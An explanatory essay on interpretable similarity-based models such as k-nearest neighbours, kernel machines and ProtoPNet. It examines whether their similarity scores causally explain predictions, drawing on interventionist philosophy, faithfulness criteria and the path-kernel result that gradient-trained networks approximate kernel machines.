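# Interpreting predictions made by similarity: what the scores show and what they do not explain

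## How a prediction is built from similarities

Some machine-learning models make predictions by measuring how similar a new input is to each of a set of stored items, then working out an answer from those measurements. Such a model labels a photograph "cardinal" because its measured similarity to stored cardinals is higher than its similarity to anything else. Computer scientists call this case-based reasoning and have studied it since at least the 1980s. According to the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), part of its appeal is that people reason the same way, as when an ornithologist identifies a bird by comparing its markings with those of species she already knows.

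A similarity-scored model computes its output from how similar the input is to a set of references. A reference can be a training example, a vector that the model learned during training, or a written description such as "a bird with a red breast". Anyone with access to the model can print the similarity scores, and many designers treat them as the explanation of the prediction. How much the scores explain depends on what the model compares and what it does to the input before comparing.

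### Nearest neighbours and kernel machines

The simplest model of this kind is the k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which dates from the early 1950s. It stores its whole training set. For a new input, it computes the distance to every stored example, picks the k closest (k is a small number, say 3), and returns the label most of them have. It needs no training in the usual sense, and the explanation of a prediction is a list of those k examples with their labels.

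Distance between raw inputs works badly for images, because two photographs of the same bird can differ at almost every pixel. Designers therefore use a neural network, called an encoder, to turn each input into a vector (a list of numbers), and the model measures distances between the vectors. The space the vectors occupy is called the latent space. *Interpretable Machine Learning* points out that learning an encoder is mathematically equivalent to learning a distance. If φ is the encoder, the distance between inputs x₁ and x₂ is ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖, so training that changes φ also changes which inputs the model counts as similar.

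A kernel machine replaces the vote with a weighted sum. A kernel K is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number for their similarity. The common Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and falls toward 0 as the distance d between them grows, at a rate that the designer sets through σ. The output for a new input x is

f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ) + b

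where x₁ to xₙ are training examples, the a's are learned weights (positive for examples of one class, negative for the other) and b is a constant. The sign of f(x) decides the class. Many of the weights usually end up at zero, so that the machine has to store only a subset of the training data, as *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) notes in its short description of the method.

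Suppose three stored examples have similarities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 to a new input, with weights 1, 1 and −2, and b is zero. The output is 0.9 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.1, so the model assigns the input to the positive class. Each product in that sum is a similarity term, which is one example's similarity times its weight. The terms are an exact decomposition of the output because they add up to it. The model is also transparent in the sense that a reader can see the quantities it combined and recompute the output from them.

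In the kernel perceptron, the earliest learner of this type (1964), the size of an example's weight is the number of times the model misclassified that example during training. A heavily weighted example was therefore hard for the model to classify, and it may not be typical of its class.

### From stored examples to prototypes

Comparing an input with thousands of stored examples is slow, and its nearest neighbours may be atypical of their class. *Interpretable Machine Learning* gives both as reasons for using prototypes instead. A prototype is a learned reference vector, and a model stores a modest number of them.

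Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, built such vectors into a neural network. Their model for handwritten digits compresses each 28 × 28 pixel image to 40 numbers and computes the squared distance from that code to each of 15 prototypes. A final layer takes weighted sums of the 15 distances, one sum per digit, and a softmax function converts the sums to probabilities. During training, one penalty pulls every prototype toward at least one encoded training image, and another pulls every encoded training image toward at least one prototype. A decoder, which reverses the encoding, turns each prototype into a picture. The network classified 99.22% of the test digits correctly.

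Digits are easy to draw from a code, but natural photographs are much harder, and the decoder did not produce realistic prototype images for them. Comparing whole images also hides which parts are similar. In an example from *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a strawberry cheesecake recipe resembles a plain cheesecake recipe in one part and a strawberry pancake recipe in another, but a single overall similarity to either recipe doesn't show this.

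### ProtoPNet, step by step

The prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, deals with both problems, and most later work builds on it. It compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, and it has no decoder. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) presented it in *This Looks Like That* and tested it mainly on photographs of 200 bird species.

The encoder consists of the convolutional layers of a standard image classifier, such as VGG-19 or ResNet-152, with two small layers added. It converts a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a grid of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell holds a patch vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version, and corresponds roughly to one area of the photograph. Every prototype is a vector of the same length. With ten prototypes per species, there are 2,000 in total. The network computes the squared distance d² from each prototype to each of the 49 patch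 vectors, or 98,000 distances per photograph.

It then converts each distance to a similarity score:

score = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The logarithm is natural, and ε is a small positive constant that keeps the fraction finite when the distance is zero. With ε = 0.0001, a squared distance of 0 gives a score of about 9.2, 0.1 gives 2.4, 1 gives 0.7, and 10 gives 0.1. The score therefore falls steeply near a perfect match and much more slowly after that. It falls by 6.8 points between 0 and 0.1, but by only 1.7 between 0.1 and 1. Each coordinate of a patch vector lies between 0 and 1, so squared distances in the latent space could in principle reach 128 or more, and most of that range is in the flatter part of the curve.

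The ceiling of 9.2 depends only on ε. Raising ε to 0.01 lowers the score for a perfect match to 4.6 points but barely changes the score at a squared distance of 0.1 (from 2.4 to 2.3). The points have no natural unit, and how much a near-perfect match outweighs a fair one is partly a design decision.

For each prototype, the network now has 49 scores and keeps only the highest. This discards the position and number of matches, so a head prototype gets the same score wherever the head appears in the picture, and two matching wings score no higher than one. In the paper's illustration, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against one of a Brewer's sparrow's head.

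The last layer multiplies each prototype's score by a weight for each species and adds up the products, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities. At the start of training, a prototype has weight 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. A later stage pushes the negative weights toward zero, because the designers wanted to avoid arguments of the form "this is species A because it does not look like species B". (Some later accounts describe the weights as strictly positive. The original network has a penalty on the negative weights and no such constraint.) Chen and colleagues print part of the resulting scoring sheet for a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker:

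| Species and prototype | Similarity score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied woodpecker, head | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Red-bellied woodpecker, wing | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Red-bellied woodpecker, third prototype | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| **Total for red-bellied woodpecker** | | | **32.736** |
| Red-cockaded woodpecker, first prototype | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| Red-cockaded woodpecker, second prototype | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
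| Red-cockaded woodpecker, third prototype | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |
| **Total for red-cockaded woodpecker** | | | **16.886** |

The three rows for the winning species account for 16.9 of its 32.7 points, so about half of the evidence is in rows that the figure leaves out, and a reader needs those rows too for the decomposition to be exact. The rows shown also illustrate how steeply the score changes with distance. If ε was 0.0001, the head's 6.499 corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.0014 and the wing's 4.392 to about 0.012, so a difference of roughly a hundredth changes the score by about two points.

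During training, gradient descent moves the prototypes freely through the latent space, so at first a prototype doesn't correspond to any picture. A step called projection then finds the closest patch vector among the photographs of the prototype's own species and replaces the prototype with it. From then on the prototype is the encoding of a patch in a real photograph, and the designers can show that patch. To decide where to crop it, they enlarge the prototype's 7 × 7 map of scores to the size of the source photograph and draw the smallest rectangle that contains the highest-scoring 5 percent of pixels.

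Projection changes the model, so it could change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that it does not change a correct prediction if the prototypes move only a little and the leading species is far enough ahead. With ten prototypes per species, the required lead is 14 to 16 points, about the same as the lead in the woodpecker example. The guarantee will not cover many predictions.

On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of the same encoder without a prototype layer (78.0% against 81.5% with ResNet-152). With the two VGG encoders, it was slightly higher.

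### What a reader can check

With a trained ProtoPNet, a reader can look at each prototype's source photograph, read the scores and weights, and redo the addition. Each prototype also has a heat map that marks where the best match lies in the new photograph, made by enlarging the 7 × 7 map of scores and laying it over the photograph.

Inspecting the prototypes can reveal faults in a model. Chen and colleagues found that prototypes whose closest training patches came from several species usually depicted background, and such prototypes can be pruned. *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes a similar fault, a prototype that responds to text printed on a mammogram. A person looking through the prototypes would quickly spot this, but the same dependence in an ordinary network could go unnoticed for years.

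The scoring sheet does not show how the encoder placed two patches close together. The woodpecker's head scored 6.499 against a stored head. The two vectors may be close because of the red crown, the texture of the feathers, the outline of the bill, or a similar blur of green behind both birds, and the score would be the same in each case. With ResNet-152 as the encoder, about 150 layers of arithmetic come before the first distance calculation, and the explanation shows none of them.

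The heat map has a related weakness called leakage, in which evidence credited to one part of the input comes from another. Each cell covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels, but convolutional layers mix information from neighbouring areas, so a cell's vector can depend on pixels well outside its square.

### The claim that the explanation is the computation

The designers' case for these models starts with a flaw in most other explanation methods, which build a separate explanation of a finished network's behaviour. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model everywhere, there would be no need for both. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and a user cannot tell which cases those are.

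An explanation can match a model's predictions without describing how the model made them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a separate explainer could produce the rule "predicted to be arrested because of race" and match the predictions well, even though the model doesn't use race. The explainer lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model used. Maps of the parts of an image that a network uses have another defect, since they can be almost identical for two different answers. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with nearly the same map for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

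A prototype network seems to escape all of this because it has no second model that could disagree with the first. The terms on the scoring sheet are the ones the network added up, and changing any of them would have changed the total. Li and colleagues called their explanations faithful to what the network computes. Chen and colleagues stressed that ProtoPNet uses its explanations during classification and does not create them afterwards. Rudin describes such explanations as "the actual computations of the model". These models are usually called "interpretable by design". *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) still uses the label, and counts instance-based models as one of three families that deserve it, alongside rules and feature-importance models.

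The claim is correct for the distances, scores, weights and sums in the last layers, and this is a real advantage over a separate explainer. It does not cover the encoder. *Interpretable Machine Learning* concedes that a person may be unable to follow the full mapping from image to features, but says the person can still verify by eye that the model has extracted a particular feature. This is weaker support than recomputing a sum, which confirms the result. A person can see that two patches both show a head and still not know whether the head is what made their vectors close.

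### Reading a score, and testing the reading

The designers' claim is now several years old, and the most thorough account of how the models have fared is a review by Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), *This looks like what?*. They started from the papers that cite ProtoPNet and kept 53 from leading venues, 42 of them about images. The variety is considerable. ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes, PIP-Net can abstain when nothing matches well, and ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree in place of the weighted sum. Yet the number of papers grew only until 2023 and then declined, and the reviewers' verdict is that these models have not become a competitive alternative to explaining ordinary networks after the fact. (They allow that some of the decline may come from how they collected the papers.)

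Some of the problems involve accuracy and training, which is awkward and can produce different prototypes when repeated on the same data. More of them concern what the similarity scores mean. Elhadri and colleagues find it unclear whether a score represents color, shape, both or neither. They recommend changing the input in controlled ways to find out, and several groups have tested the designers' claim this way.

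Such tests check diagnostic readings, which are inferences from a score to what the model relies on. For example, someone might see that the beak prototype scored high and infer that the model used the beak. A parent makes the same kind of inference on seeing a high mark for "style" on an essay and concluding that good sentences earned it. The mark is genuine and counted toward the total, but the teacher may have given it for neat handwriting. To find out, someone would have to hand in the same essay typed and see whether the mark changed.

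An ablation removes or replaces one component and measures the change in the output. Replacing a handwritten page with a typed copy, for example, removes the handwriting so that its effect can be measured. In a similarity-scored model, the component can be a term of the sum, a region of the image or a training example. To ablate a training example, the experimenter retrains the model without it. The resulting change in a prediction is that example's influence.

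Sensitivity analysis involves making small or graded changes to an input and recording how the scores and output change. For a bird classifier, this could mean shifting the hue of a photograph slightly, then a little more.

Either method can support a causal account, which is a statement of how the output would change if a named thing changed and the rest stayed fixed. For the terms of the sum, this takes only arithmetic. Removing the head prototype from the woodpecker's sheet lowers its total from 32.7 to 25.1, still well above the red-cockaded woodpecker's 16.9. Removing all three printed rows lowers it to 15.8, just below the red-cockaded woodpecker's total. Testing the effect of the bird's actual head requires painting it out of the photograph and running the encoder again, and the new patch vectors may change every score on the sheet.

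## What would make similarity terms a causal explanation

Someone who says that ProtoPNet predicted "red-bellied woodpecker" because of the head could mean the head prototype's term in the sum or the head in the photograph. A theory of explanation from the philosophy of science helps distinguish such claims.

### Explanation as intervention

Interventionism is a theory of causal explanation whose best-known advocate is the philosopher James Woodward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, interventionists hold that C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention is a manipulation of C that can affect E only through C, as in a randomized experiment. A causal explanation combines the actual value of C with a true generalization about how E depends on C, which together show how E would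 have differed if C had been different.

The requirement rules out irrelevant facts. A man who takes birth control pills doesn't become pregnant, but the pills don't explain why, because he wouldn't have become pregnant without them. Likewise, a prototype with a high similarity score and a weight of zero appears on the scoring sheet but doesn't explain the total, because changing its score wouldn't change the total.

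*Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (Hitchcock and Woodward, 2003) discusses an example with the same form as a sum of similarities, in which a plant's height is a₁ times the water it receives, plus a₂ times the fertilizer, plus an error. The formula is explanatory if giving the plant more water would change its height by about a₁ times the extra amount. Hitchcock and Woodward call it "explanatory, but only minimally so", because it holds over a narrow range of conditions and leaves out the physiology of growth.

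On their account, an explanation is deeper when it holds under a wider range of interventions, and above all when it turns background conditions into variables. Galileo's law gives the time an object takes to fall from a given height. Newton's laws add the planet's mass and radius as variables, so they also cover a fall on Mars.

### Four things to change

In a similarity-scored model, an experimenter can intervene in four places:

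| What the experimenter changes | What stays fixed | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| A term in the final sum | The input, the encoder, the references and the other terms | How much of the total depends on that term |
| The input | The encoder, the references and the weights | Which properties of the input the model responds to |
| A reference (a prototype or description) | The input, the encoder and the weights | Whether the content of that reference matters |
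| The training set, followed by new training | The training procedure and the input | How much the prediction depends on the removed examples (their influence) |

A score can be causal in one of these senses and not in another. Suppose someone recolors the woodpecker's red crown gray and the head's similarity score falls only from 6.5 to 6.4. The head term still contributes about 7.6 points to the total, but the color of the crown contributes almost nothing. Or suppose someone retrains the model without the photograph that supplied the head prototype. Another photograph of a similar head may supply nearly the same prototype, so the deleted photograph would have little influence on the prediction even though the term is large. With text references, a description could add points to a total even if unrelated words would have added just as many.

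Removing an example's vote can have a different effect from removing the example from the training set, even in a nearest-neighbours classifier. Suppose k is 3 and the four closest stored examples are, in order, two cardinals and then two tanagers. The vote is 2 to 1 for "cardinal". Removing the first cardinal's vote from the count leaves a tie. If we instead delete that cardinal from the training set, the second tanager moves into the top three and the answer becomes "tanager".

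Changes to the input need particular care because they must affect the output only through the property under test. Hitchcock and Woodward imagine someone watering the plant with a high-pressure hose that damages it, so the plant's height reflects the damage as well as the water. A gray rectangle over the bird's head has a similar defect, since it removes the head but also adds a hard-edged gray shape that may never have appeared in the encoder's training data. If the total falls by ten points, the added shape may have caused some of the drop.

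### A term is trivially a cause of its total

Deleting a similarity term always changes the total by exactly that term's value. By the interventionist test, the term is a cause of the output, so the designers of prototype networks can say that their explanation cites real causes.

One could object that a total follows from its terms by arithmetic, not causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes explanations in which people can change the explaining factor but the dependence is mathematical, much as it is here. Königsberg could add or demolish a bridge, for example, but whether a walker can cross every bridge exactly once follows from the layout by a proof. Many philosophers class such explanations as non-causal. Interventionists, however, count an explanation of a computation as causal if it correctly describes how the outputs vary under interventions on the inputs. A computer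 running ProtoPNet is also a physical machine, and overwriting one stored number changes what it does next. The label matters little here because both sides agree about what happens when someone deletes the term.

A more serious reply is that deleting a similarity term does not test how the encoder produced it. When the experimenter sets the term's value by hand, the value no longer depends on the encoder's processing of the photograph, as it normally would. Deleting the head's term would therefore lower the score by the same 7.669 points whether the encoder had matched the crown or the background, and repeating the experiment would not show which.

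On Hitchcock and Woodward's account of depth, the scoring sheet's sum is a shallow explanation of why the model chose this species, because it leaves everything about the bird in the background. The sum does hold under a wider range of changes than the plant formula, since the designers defined the output so that it holds under every change to its terms. A deeper explanation would include crown color, bill shape and scenery as variables and state how the score depends on each.

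It isn't obvious how much detail such an account should have. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that early interventionism could not show high-level explanations to be better than low-level ones, because the low-level account always seems to answer more questions about what would have happened under different conditions. This is a practical difficulty with neural networks, where the complete list of weights is available and determines the answer to every such question about the model, but is too detailed for anyone to understand.

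According to the encyclopedia entry, any one carcinogen in smoke accounts for only a narrow subset of lung cancer cases, while smoking makes a difference to most of them. Crown color could be related to pixels in a similar way, making a difference across many photographs where any single pixel matters in few. "It used the red crown" would then be a sensible kind of causal claim to make about a model, and we could test it by recoloring crowns.

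### Models that decide and models that imitate

All of this assumes that the similarity-scored model makes the decision. Some such models instead explain a decision that another system has already made. In the "twin systems" of Eoin Kenny and Mark Keane, a neural network makes the prediction, and a nearest-neighbours model that uses weights taken from the network finds similar training cases to show the user. Removing a case from the list changes the explanation but not the network's prediction, so the transparency of the nearest-neighbours model does not extend to the network.

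How much this matters depends on how closely the imitation follows the original, and matching outputs are weak evidence of that. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, repeated an audit of Amazon's product recommendations by the news organization The Markup. Auditors cannot query Amazon's system, so The Markup had trained a model on scraped listings to mimic its rankings. Rawal and colleagues trained five mimics, with accuracies between 69% and 72%, and explained them with SHAP, which measures how a model's output responds to changes in each input feature. For The Markup's version, the most important feature was whether the brand was Amazon's own, followed by the product's reviews. SHAP gave a different explanation for an equally accurate mimic of the same type with different settings.

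These mimics were not similarity-scored models, but the same problem applies to models that are. Rawal and colleagues identify two sources of error in such an audit: the mimic may work differently from the original system, and SHAP may misdescribe the mimic. Using a similarity-scored mimic would remove much of the second error, since anyone could read its terms directly. But the mimic might still work differently from the original system, and a neat scoring sheet might make that harder to notice.

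### Whether every explanation is a causal question

Some researchers think the whole field of explainable AI should adopt the causal standard. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, calls explainable AI "causality in disguise" and attributes its persistent disagreements to neglect of the causal model behind each system. He sorts the field's questions into three pairs, which concern the data (what explains their distribution, and what factors generate them), the model (how it turns inputs into outputs, and how its internal mechanisms work), and single decisions (why the model made this one, and why it would differ for another input).

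Karimi then offers two theorems about structural causal models. A structural causal model consists of variables, an equation for each variable that gives its value from its causes, and a probability distribution over outside factors. The first theorem states that access to the true model is sufficient to answer all six questions accurately and completely. The second states that access to the true model is also necessary, because a model with even one wrong equation must give a wrong answer to at least one of the six questions.

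Karimi's second theorem shows that a wrong causal model gives a wrong answer to at least one of the six questions, but not that a particular question, such as whether the crown mattered, requires the whole model. The result follows almost immediately from his definition of an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model, and his assumption that any two different models disagree on at least one of the questions. He denies that this is a tautology and presents the theorems as an ideal that practical methods approximate. That is a reasonable defense of the ideal, but it doesn't extend the result to individual questions.

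The first theorem has an awkward consequence for trained networks, because anyone who has a network's file already has its complete causal model. The layers are the variables, and the weights fix the equations. Chen and colleagues had this model for ProtoPNet and still could not tell from it whether the head prototype responded to the crown. Karimi accepts much of this. He writes that even a perfect causal model of pixels would be unhelpful until someone translated it into concepts that people use, and that no single correct set of concepts exists. The obstacle to explaining a prototype network is choosing the right variables and running the experiments.

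His distinction between the model's causal structure and the world's is more useful here. An explanation might be that a rejected borrower would have gotten the loan with a higher level of education. This can be true of the model, which accepts any combination of inputs, but still mislead the borrower, because getting a degree takes years and may also raise their salary.

Rawal and colleagues provide a case where the two kinds of question have different answers. They altered a diabetes dataset so that age no longer correlated with the disease, trained a model on it, and found that SHAP and a similar method, LIME, still gave age some importance. They count this as a failure because they wanted to learn about diabetes. But if the model's output did change with age, SHAP was right about the model. Likewise, a prototype's score could respond strongly to green foliage even though foliage has no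 part in making a bird a woodpecker.

### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

If explanations make causal claims, we should be able to score them by experiment. Researchers have proposed many such scores, usually as measures of faithfulness, and the scores can conflict. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) analyze eight of them and find that they differ in three choices: which altered inputs the evaluator runs the model on (the comparison), which response counts in the explanation's favor (the assessment), and how the results are combined into one number, such as an average or a correlation (the aggregation).

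Their worked case uses a model with four features and an output of 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They use three criteria to evaluate three explanations that give the features different importance values. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output predicted from the importance values and the actual change. Sufficiency is the drop in output when only the two top-ranked features remain. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those two are removed.

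| Importance of features 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does better on one measure. The first gives the single-feature drops exactly, so its infidelity is zero, but features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement. A list of important features could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it, and the list alone doesn't show which.

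The example is constructed, so it shows that reversals can happen but not how often. It also depends on interactions between features, and the last layer of a prototype network has none. If the features are the rows of the woodpecker's sheet and the output is the species total, the printed points predict the effect of every deletion exactly. The rows with the most points also preserve the most of the total when only they remain, and lower it the most when deleted, so the sheet's own points rank first on all three criteria. Reversals become possible again in the encoder, where a red crown may raise the score only in combination with a long bill.

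The framework also covers only tests that run a fixed model on altered inputs, which excludes retraining, and it judges an explanation solely by the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs. Shanklin and colleagues mention a rival view, on which an explanation is faithful if it is part of the model's internal computation, but none of the criteria they reconstruct express it. That omission matters for prototype networks because ProtoPNet's designers called their explanations faithful in this sense. A scoring sheet can be perfectly faithful in that way even if the claim "it used the crown" fails every test on altered photographs.

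Shanklin and colleagues say that the purpose of an explanation should guide the choice of test, and illustrate this with credit refusals, where US law requires lenders to state their principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by dividing the difference in score between the applicant and an approved reference profile. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points of risk, but only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 points each to the short history and the heavy credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the credit use would have removed all 4 points, and the notice would not prompt an applicant whose credit use was misreported to check it. If the notice is meant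 to help people find such errors, this is a poor choice of reasons, even though the division of points is exact.

### Transparency without a causal claim

Publishing the terms of a score can be useful even if nobody knows what caused them, because readers can recompute the total, catch a wrong entry and dispute a weight. US credit rules require some of this openness. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the official interpretation of the rules requires that the reasons from a credit scoring system "relate only to those factors actually scored", but it does not require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

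Karimi also allows that explanations based on correlation, without causal grounding, may suffice when the goal is to detect patterns, biases or anomalies and not to intervene. A prototype that shows printed text on a mammogram is useful in this way because it gives a radiologist a reason to investigate before anyone has established what the model responds to.

Rawal and colleagues go further and build a method on prediction alone. Their Rule of Thumb method estimates how much knowing a feature's value should change an observer's forecast of the system's output, and it needs only recorded inputs and outputs. On the Amazon data, it picked out whether Amazon itself sold the product, a feature the audit of the mimics had missed. Rawal and colleagues suggest that such evidence could help enforce the EU's Digital Markets Act, where proof of a causal link is not strictly necessary. Like a mimic,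 the method fits a model to recorded outputs, and it avoids the mimics' problem largely because its results are claims about prediction, which are weaker than claims about cause. If products sold by Amazon also tended to arrive sooner, and the system rewarded delivery speed rather than the seller, the sold-by-Amazon feature could still look important.

These benefits depend on the reader knowing what the entries stand for. An applicant can check "late payments" against bank records because the term has a meaning outside the credit model. The entry "red-bellied woodpecker, head, 6.499" gets its meaning from a cropped photograph, and someone has to change the bird or its surroundings to test whether the label fits.

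## What mathematics guarantees about a sum of similarities

The scores on a prototype network's scoring sheet add up exactly to the network's output. An ordinary neural network comes with no such list of terms, but its output is also, at least approximately, a sum of similarities, with one term for each training example.

### The path kernel

Pedro Domingos proved this in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*. Gradient descent is the standard way to train a network. It starts from initial weights and repeatedly changes them a little in the direction that reduces the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on the training examples. A setting called the learning rate controls the size of each step.

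The theorem concerns the limit in which the learning rate shrinks to zero and the weights move along a smooth curve. In that limit, the trained model's output for an input x is a kernel machine's sum, a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ) + b, where x₁, …, xₙ are all the training examples and b is the model's output for x before training. Domingos calls K the path kernel.

The path kernel compares gradients. The gradient of a model at an input is a list with one number per weight, which gives the rate at which the output for that input changes as the weight changes. For a network with 20 million weights, it has 20 million entries. The tangent kernel of two inputs is the dot product of their gradients: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. It is positive if adjusting the weights to raise the output for one input also raises the output for the other, and negative if it lowers it. Its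 value changes as the weights change, and the path kernel accumulates it over the whole of training:

K(x, x′) = ∫ ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′) dt

Two inputs are therefore similar if training that moved the output for one also tended to move the output for the other, even if the inputs don't look alike. Domingos gives the example of the peaks of a sine wave, which can be arbitrarily far apart as inputs but are all close in gradient space.

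The proof is mostly bookkeeping. At each moment of training, every weight moves at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss in that weight. The loss is a sum over training examples, so the movement is a sum of pushes, one from each example. By the chain rule, the output for x then changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −[L′₁ ∇f(x) · ∇f(x₁) + … + L′ₙ ∇f(x) · ∇f(xₙ)]

where L′ᵢ is the rate at which the loss would grow if the model's output for example i rose. Adding this up from the start of training to the end gives the total change in the output for x, already split by training example. The last step multiplies and divides each example's share by K(x, xᵢ), and the quotient becomes the weight aᵢ. It equals the average of −L′ᵢ over training, with each moment weighted by the tangent kernel at that moment.

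Domingos argued that this result goes a long way toward making deep networks interpretable, because it makes a trained network's weights a superposition of its training examples. People already try to explain predictions by looking for similar training examples, and with the path kernel they would know exactly which space to search.

### Weights that change with the query

In an ordinary kernel machine, training fixes the weights, and only the similarities vary with the input. In Domingos's formula, the weights also depend on the query x, because x enters both the average and the division that produced them. The term b depends on x too. Domingos concedes this in a remark after the proof, but adds that the weights still play a similar role to those of an ordinary kernel machine.

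If the weights may vary freely with the query, any function can be written as a weighted sum of similarities. Take a single stored example x₁ and a Gaussian kernel, which is never zero, and set a₁ = f(x)/K(x, x₁) for each query x. The "sum" then reproduces f exactly. Domingos's weights aren't free in this way, since they come from a particular training run, so his theorem does have content. But that content is the record of which examples changed the output and when, and describing it as a kernel machine adds little. Because the weights still depend on the query, a reader who finds that an example has a large weight for one query cannot assume the same for the next.

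Domingos mentions the option of moving the loss slopes L′ᵢ inside the kernel instead, so that every weight is −1. But the similarity then depends on the label of only one of the two inputs. In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) object to an earlier construction of this type because it isn't symmetric, so a robin could be more similar to a sparrow than the sparrow is to the robin.

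### Exact sums for finite training steps

Real training takes steps of finite size, so the smooth curve in Domingos's proof is an idealization. Bell and colleagues avoid it by connecting the network's actual weights before and after each step with a straight line. They use each training example's gradient at the start of the step, since gradient descent computed it there, and average the query's gradient along the line. The dot products of these two gradients, multiplied by the loss slopes and added up over all steps and examples, give the exact change in the output.

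In general this is a collection of kernel machines, one for each training step. For classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, Bell and colleagues merge the collection into a single machine with fixed weights. They count the last operation, which turns class scores into log-probabilities, as part of the network, so the loss on an example is minus the log-probability of its correct class. The slope of this loss with respect to the log-probabilities is always −1 for the correct class and 0 for every other, so the weights no longer depend on the query or on the stage of training. To make b constant too, they start the final layer at zero, which gives the untrained network the same output for every input.

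The formula works in practice, but it takes a lot of computation and storage. On artificial data with three classes, the sum matched a small network's predictions to machine precision. On the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, the match depended on how many points Bell and colleagues used to compute the average along each line. The sum clearly differed from the network's predictions with one point per line, as in earlier approximations, but agreed closely with 200. They had to save the network's weights at every training step, then reload each copy and compute gradients for every training image.

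In the artificial data, the similarities did not follow ordinary distance from the test point, and some examples near the boundaries between classes counted for more than others in their class. Bell and colleagues conclude that most of the contributions to a prediction measure an overall change in the network's internal representation. If so, a large term for a training example is weak evidence that the network treats the test input as a similar case.

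The split between examples is also not unique. Bell and colleagues note that the straight line is only one way to connect two sets of weights, and that changing the weights one at a time gives equally valid kernels with the same total. Suppose the output for a query is the product of two weights, u and v. In one training step, example A raises u from 1 to 2 and example B raises v from 1 to 3, so the output rises from 1 to 6. The credit adds up to exactly 5 on each of three paths, but the split differs. Along the straight line, A gets 2 and B gets 3. If u changes first, A gets 1 and B gets 4. If v changes first, A gets 3 and B gets 2.

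### Other optimizers and other kinds of model

Developers usually train with stochastic gradient descent rather than plain gradient descent, computing each step from a random batch of examples, or with variants such as Adam, which also average past gradients and rescale them separately for each weight. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, derive versions of the theorem for four such methods. They replace the discrete steps with a continuous random process that has nearly the same averages, and track the output along that process.

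These formulas give the expected output, averaged over all the random batches that training might have drawn, with an error proportional to the learning rate. For Adam, the error bound shrinks only with the square root of the learning rate. The proofs also require the network to be smooth, which excludes networks with the common ReLU activation function except within regions where no unit switches on or off. The exact version is better suited to explaining one prediction by one trained network, because it follows a particular training run, and it also covers random batches.

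The new formulas do show that similarity can depend on the training method. With momentum, which carries past gradients forward, an example's effect at one moment continues to change the output later, though it decays exponentially. RMSprop, which rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, changes the kernel itself, because weights whose gradients have been large or erratic count for less in the dot product. Two photographs could therefore be similar in a network trained with one method and dissimilar in a network trained with another.

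Guo and colleagues derive similar sums for diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise, and for generative adversarial networks, which generate images by learning to fool a second network trained to distinguish real images from generated ones. Domingos extends his result to every probabilistic model trained by gradient descent. Nobody calls all of these models interpretable by design. If an exact or nearly exact sum of similarities were enough to make a model interpretable, almost every modern model would qualify, including the opaque image classifiers that prototype networks were meant to improve on.

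ProtoPNet's sum is distinctive in other ways that help a reader. The network computes the sum each time it makes a prediction, whereas computing the path kernel requires replaying the training. The sum has ten terms per bird species, few enough to print, and each term comes with a picture. But the mathematics does not guarantee that a picture describes what its term measures.

### Two data points and two kinds of credit

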